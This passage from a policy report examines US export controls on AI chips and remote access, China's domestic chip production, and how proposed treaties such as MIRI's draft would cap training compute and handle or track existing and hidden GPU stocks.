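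Unlike a ban on sales, the new rule can affect older chips. If a foreign data center starts using installed chips to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs US permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If operators comply, Chinese companies could lose much of this compute within months, even though the chips still work. Data centers can keep running commercial recommendation systems for these companies, such as those used by online shops.

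The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 for each B300, that much money would buy roughly 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China could use at the end of 2025. The number would be lower if part of the money went to networking equipment. Nvidia's Colette Kress said the rule would not reduce total revenue because other customers were waiting, which implies that the chips would go to China's competitors instead.

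The rule may not last in its current form. Both law firms describe parts of its legal basis as contestable or new, and WilmerHale notes that BIS previously supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which is due to be included with the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, also contains provisions on remote access. If Congress passes them, they could strengthen the restriction's legal basis.

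### Chips made in China

Huawei was the largest Chinese supplier by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's figures put its total at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Nvidia's lawful sales to China since 2020. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's worldwide output is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the 8-bit speed of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

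Huawei's 2026 output would expand the stock of AI chips inside China, now 1.8 million H100-equivalents, by a factor of about 1.5. If as many chips were also diverted to China as Epoch AI estimates for 2025 (480,000 H100-equivalents), the factor would be about 1.75. The world's stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, so domestic chips slow the widening of the gap between China's stock and the world's but don't close it.

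Part of Huawei's domestic production depends on foreign parts that it stockpiled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that leftover Samsung memory from before 2025 and memory smuggled in 2025 could provide enough memory for about 430,000 chips in 2026, more than a quarter of Huawei's total. It expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. If so, the December 2024 restriction on memory would take full effect about two years after BIS issued it. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

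Huawei is more competitive in inference than in training. The version of the Ascend 950 that uses HBM has about as much memory bandwidth as an H100. If it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300. Huawei also links 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks. A country could therefore run a large AI industry on domestic chips while struggling to train the most advanced models.

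Training on Huawei chips has been difficult so far. SemiAnalysis reported that using them delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek was still producing most of its tokens on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that domestic chips had never been predominant among leading Chinese developers. This could change, as DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, and Huawei has brought its next chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

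### Selling older generations to China

By selling China chips that US developers are already replacing, the United States can earn money and keep Chinese companies dependent on US technology while staying ahead. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip when BIS opened the way for its sale to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls.

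Opponents of the January rule focus on quantity. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, estimated that it could allow about two million H200-class chips into China, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. That would have more than doubled the compute inside the country. The H200 is less efficient than newer chips, but a buyer with enough electricity can compensate by running more of them. Creative Strategies expects China to accept higher power use in return for more control over its supply. McGuire also argued for keeping the controls in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, on the grounds that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

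The events of 2026 weaken Huang's argument in the short term. Huawei's output was limited by its supply of memory, so losing some customers to Nvidia would not necessarily have reduced that output. Even when Washington allowed sales, Beijing protected Huawei's market by barring the H20 and holding back the H200. Huang's argument may be stronger over a longer period, because more customers would give Huawei revenue and help it improve its software.

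Washington had approved sales of about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and AMD's MI325X, according to records cited by The Korea Times. An approval can still matter after the policy changes. For example, if Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they would add about a third to the compute inside China at the end of 2025. A new US export ban might be too late to prevent this, because the chips are already in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China.

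The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the ban ran from January 2027 to mid-2028 and the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would be about four times as large when the ban ended. Blackwell would by then be a four-year-old design, near the end of its expected frontier life. But a million B200s would still supply as much compute as 2.5 million H100s, more than all the AI chips in China supplied at the end of 2025.

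## Caps and production halts

A worldwide halt to AI chip production would stop the installed stock from growing within months, but half of the existing capacity would probably still be running four to eight years later. A limit on how owners use their chips could take effect much sooner, because it covers old chips as well as new ones. The most detailed treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies mainly on limits on use. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Scher and colleagues drafted the full treaty text and acknowledged that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

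### What a limit can apply to

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists two options for limiting chip production, a maximum number of chips per factory and a complete shutdown, which outsiders could check with satellite images and electricity records. Either could start at once, but chips that had already left the factory would still reach data centers. If installation takes three months and the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, running capacity would rise by about another 25% before it began to fall.

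The effect of a cap on total installed compute depends on its level and on the unit it counts. Chipmakers had sold about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, a cap of 62 million would have had no effect for nine months. A cap of 31 million would have let owners add new chips only as they retired old ones. To meet a cap of 15.5 million, owners would have had to either switch off half their capacity or stop buying chips and wait years for that half to wear out. If the cap counted chips instead of H100-equivalents, an owner could replace each H100 with a Rubin chip and get almost nine times the capacity.

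Operators can comply with a limit on cluster size by changing the network, without replacing any chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the chips. However, developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so several permitted clusters might together do the work of one that exceeds the limit.

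A limit on use, such as a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, can apply to every chip from the day the limit is adopted. In practice, it takes effect when inspectors know where the chips are and what they are running.

### How fast the stock would shrink after a halt

Chips would be young when production stopped. In a stock that has grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, the average unit of capacity is 1/ln 2.5, or about 1.1 years, old. The share of capacity left t years after the halt is:

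share left = ∫ 2.5^(−a) S(a + t) da ÷ ∫ 2.5^(−a) S(a) da

Here, a is a chip's age at the halt, and S(x) is the share of chips that last longer than x years. The factor 2.5^(−a) gives older chips less weight because owners installed less capacity in earlier years. The table uses the three average lifespans that Epoch AI tested, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The results are this report's own calculation, not a published forecast.

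| Years after the halt | Average life 3 years | Average life 5 years | Average life 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2 | 59% | 88% | over 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 73% | 99% |
| 4 | 14% | 51% | 97% |
| 6 | 1% | 12% | 86% |
| 8 | under 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | under 1% | under 1% | 12% |

After production halts, half the capacity is gone in 2.3, 4.1 or 8.0 years, depending on the average lifespan assumed. Each figure is roughly that lifespan minus the year or so that the chips had already been in use. Evidence on failures supports the two longer lifespans. The 30 percent yearly loss assumed in *GATE* (2025), which is too fast for physical failure, would halve the stock in 1.9 years. If growth had slowed to 1.5 times a year long before the halt, the chips would be older, and with a five-year average life, half the capacity would be gone after about 3.5 years.

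Most of a halt's effect comes from the growth it prevents. After four years, the stock would be 39 times as large if it grew 2.5-fold a year, but half its original size under a halt. The remaining chips could still do a lot of computation. If production had stopped at 31 million H100-equivalents, and chips lasted five years on average, 3.8 million would be left after six years. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 18 hours.

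The real decline would probably be slower than the table suggests, because owners who can't buy new chips will take better care of old ones. They could repair boards they would throw away today, and take working parts from dead servers. Factories might also keep making fans, power supplies and connectors, since a halt on AI chips need not cover them. Titan's GPUs failed because of a corroded resistor, the kind of part an owner who can't buy new chips would replace.

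Lighter use would also help chips last longer, since Oak Ridge found that busier GPUs failed more often. Owners could run chips at lower power or keep some in storage. An owner who ran half of a fleet and stored the rest would start with less computing power but could maintain it for much longer, provided the stored chips did not corrode.

### Better algorithms can outweigh the loss

Scher and colleagues assume that training methods become three times as efficient each year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute requirement halved about every eight months. Their 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to methods becoming 1.8 to 5.3 times as efficient each year. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023, so the rate in 2026 could be outside that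 range.

Even the low estimate of efficiency gains, 1.8-fold a year, is more than enough to offset wear. If chips last five years on average, gains of 18 percent a year would make up for the loss of half of them. If efficiency triples each year, the chips left after four years could do the equivalent of 42 times as much training as the whole stock could at the start. If it grows 1.8-fold a year, they could do about 5.5 times as much, and the stock would not fall below its original usefulness until about the eighth year.

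A halt would probably slow these gains, because researchers use a lot of compute to test new methods, but it might not stop them. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They therefore propose restricting research on more efficient training, which many readers will find the hardest part of the plan to accept.

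### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes low limits on training compute because it argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers could keep running these and other existing models, but could not train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

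These limits apply to chips of any age, so the draft has to bring older chips under inspection quickly. Within 120 days, each country would have to find and register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay in place, with inspectors, cameras, and meters on their power and network traffic. Clusters below 1,000 would move to secure sites, and their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Owners would keep legal title in either case. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

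An appendix sets out a schedule by cluster size. Its last column gives the time a cluster of the minimum size would take to reach the 10^24 limit when training at 8-bit precision and half its rated speed.

| Clusters larger than | Authorities find and monitor them by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
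| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines roughly match how long each size of cluster would need to break the rule, which is a sensible way to order the work. But the last row conflicts with the 120 days in the main text, and a real treaty would have to pick one. The two-year deadline also assumes that the research restrictions work. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, after two years two H100s could do what 16 did at the start.

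Scher and colleagues propose several ways for governments to deal with older chips besides inspection. A government could buy them, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was being used for, its owner would have to power it off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off. A broken chip would count as working until officials supervised its destruction and issued a certificate. Owners would need permission to salvage or sell its parts, which would limit the repairs that could keep unregistered chips running.

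The draft would let factories keep making chips if inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication to a registered site. Factories whose chips could not be tracked would have to stop. The United States and China could also limit yearly output to what was needed to replace aging chips and allow modest expansion. A limit that allowed only replacement would be severe, because only about 4 percent of a young stock wears out in the first year if chips last five years on average. For the mid-2026 stock, that is 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of what Nvidia alone will produce in 2026.

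### How other proposals treat older chips

A year before the MIRI draft, which Scher also worked on, Scher and Thiergart focused on how countries could check each other's compliance. They assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and wanted verification to make a forbidden training run take at least 100 times as long. Countries would declare their data centers, and inspectors would count a random sample of the chips and install cameras. Moving chips to fewer sites would make inspection easier. In a later stage, existing chips would be retrofitted with a version of FlexHEG. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing it would take one to two years and that producing and fitting it would take another year, so verification would depend on inspectors for the first two or three years.

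They also advised governments to track chips rather than rely on searching for secret data centers, because small sites are easy to hide and could train a model together. Sales records are a better starting point, since every chip came from one of a few factories.

Other groups have proposed much higher limits. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) proposes an international agency that would cap computation and could lower the cap as algorithms improved. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and list Aguirre's limits as 10^27 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, or about 100,000 H100s. They also cover the "Pause Button" proposal (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), which would limit training runs to 10^25 FLOP and cap chip production. Ansari describes its main enforcement tool as a tamper-proof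 counter that stops a chip once it reaches a set amount of work. Existing chips don't have one. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

| Proposal | How officials would learn about older chips | What would happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Compulsory declaration, checked against sales records, power use and satellite images | Monitoring in place or a move to a secure site; shutdown if inspectors cannot verify use; optional buyback; supervised destruction of discarded chips |
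| Scher and Thiergart | Declaration by countries, then sample counts | Cameras, possibly fewer sites, and later a retrofit |
| Pause Button | Inspections of known facilities | Continued use under licenses and limits on connections between chips |
| *Keep the Future Human* | A location registry and reports of computation | Continued use below the cap, with remote shutdown where the hardware allows it |

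Koopmanschap and Barten found no measures for detecting hidden facilities in either of the last two proposals. This gap matters more when the limit is lower, because governments then have to find far more of the older chips. A developer running H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed for 90 days would need 325,000 of them to reach 10^27 FLOP, a cluster that is very hard to hide, but only 325 to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

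### Hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that governments might miss about a million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of them to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that officials could trace much of the rest. The remaining chips are probably in many places, and their owners may not be hiding them, so a million is better read as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster than as an estimate of its size.

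Satellite images can usually reveal a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A data center with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin because it comes from one open-source study, whose software missed all four of the smaller sites in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but owners trying to hide a site would make it harder to find.

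Newer chips are even harder to find by their electricity use, because they supply more computing capacity per watt. By SemiAnalysis's power figures, ten megawatts can run about 7,300 H100s or 4,700 GB300s, and the GB300s together supply roughly 60 percent more computing capacity.

Governments need to complete this search only once if they track every chip that leaves a factory from then on. The hidden stock then can't grow and will slowly wear out, though that could take a long time. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. If half its chips failed over four years, the same computation would take 58 days, and better algorithms could more than make up the difference.

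Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't ignore existing chips, even if new ones would soon outnumber them, because the effectiveness of a ban on training depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of all chips. If the agreement also stops production, that share won't fall either, because no new chips will be added.

### Cost, lost benefits and enforcement

Buying out the whole stock of 31 million H100-equivalents would cost roughly $500 billion for the chips alone, at the B300's price of about $16,000 per H100-equivalent. MIRI's plan would cost much less, because most owners would keep their chips and go on earning money from permitted work. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. It is less clear whether the government would also have to compensate an owner for a ban on training.

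The larger loss would be the AI that nobody builds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful capabilities and the US lead in AI, and would hurt financial markets. They argue that people could still use existing models, and that officials could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. These exceptions would preserve some of the benefits, but not the general progress in AI that produced many of them. The case for accepting these losses depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, which can't be determined from chip lifespans.

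The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US national security think tank, objects that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, which is a general-purpose technology. It says countries are competing over industrial inputs such as computing power, factories and talent. It also argues that China gains if others slow down while China catches up. The first objection is weaker against a cap on chips than against a cap on AI systems, because inspectors can count two of the inputs the institute names, computing power and factories. The second is a serious obstacle to getting an agreement signed, because a country that is behind may want a pause only until it catches up.

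Countries might also refuse to join. In reply to this objection, MIRI argued that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could hold back other countries even if not all of them joined. The concentration of chipmaking supports this argument for new chips, but not for chips a country already has. A country that left the agreement with 3 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a day. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring a year's notice and the removal or destruction of the departing country's large clusters, but a government that has decided to leave may not cooperate.

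Destroying chips while the agreement still held would give much more warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for destroying existing equipment, since it named the warships that each country had to scrap. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring because it preserves the benefits of existing AI, but they concede that it leaves less time to react if somebody breaks the rules.

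### Buying before the start date

If governments announced a cap in advance, buyers would have a reason to order chips before it took effect. Nobody has announced a worldwide cap, so there is no direct evidence of how large the rush would be. Huawei's stockpiling of foreign parts in 2024 and 2025 shows that companies buy ahead when they fear losing a supplier.

In a market as tight as that of 2026, a rush to buy chips before a halt would mostly raise prices. The length of the notice would affect the stock more than the rush would. Suppose governments announce a halt one year ahead, when the stock is 100 units and would normally grow to 250 by the time the halt starts. If the announcement led factories to produce a fifth more, owners would add 180 units instead of 150. The rush would account for 30 of those units and the year of notice for the other 150.

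The effect on old chips depends on the kind of limit. Before a production halt, owners would expect rental prices to rise as chips wore out, so they would keep old chips, buy spare parts and bid up the price of used hardware. If each company's share of a total cap depended on how much it owned at the start, a company might even keep chips that earned less than they cost to run. A cap on the number of chips would have the opposite effect, because owners would retire old chips early to make room for the fastest ones available.

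A ban on large training runs gives companies less reason to hoard chips, since they could not use the extra chips for the largest runs once the ban starts. But it also gives them a reason to finish those runs before then. The resulting models would still exist after the ban starts, though MIRI's limit on further training of existing models would restrict what developers could do with them.

Governments could reduce the incentive to buy early by basing each owner's share on holdings at a date before the announcement. They could also limit production from the day of the announcement. In a buyback, governments could pay the price from that same earlier date. Chip prices would probably jump once owners knew that no more were coming, and a government that had promised to pay the market price would have to pay the increase its own policy had caused.

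The MIRI draft lets the United States and China limit production to prevent stockpiling, but only once the agreement is in force. It suggests reaching that point in stages, beginning with voluntary disclosure and joint research, which would give buyers plenty of warning. Scher and colleagues recognize that bringing clusters under monitoring in stages similarly gives countries more time to hide chips. But under their plan, countries would start tracking chips in the first stage, well before any limit applies. If the tracking worked, chips bought in a rush would at least be on record when the limits began.
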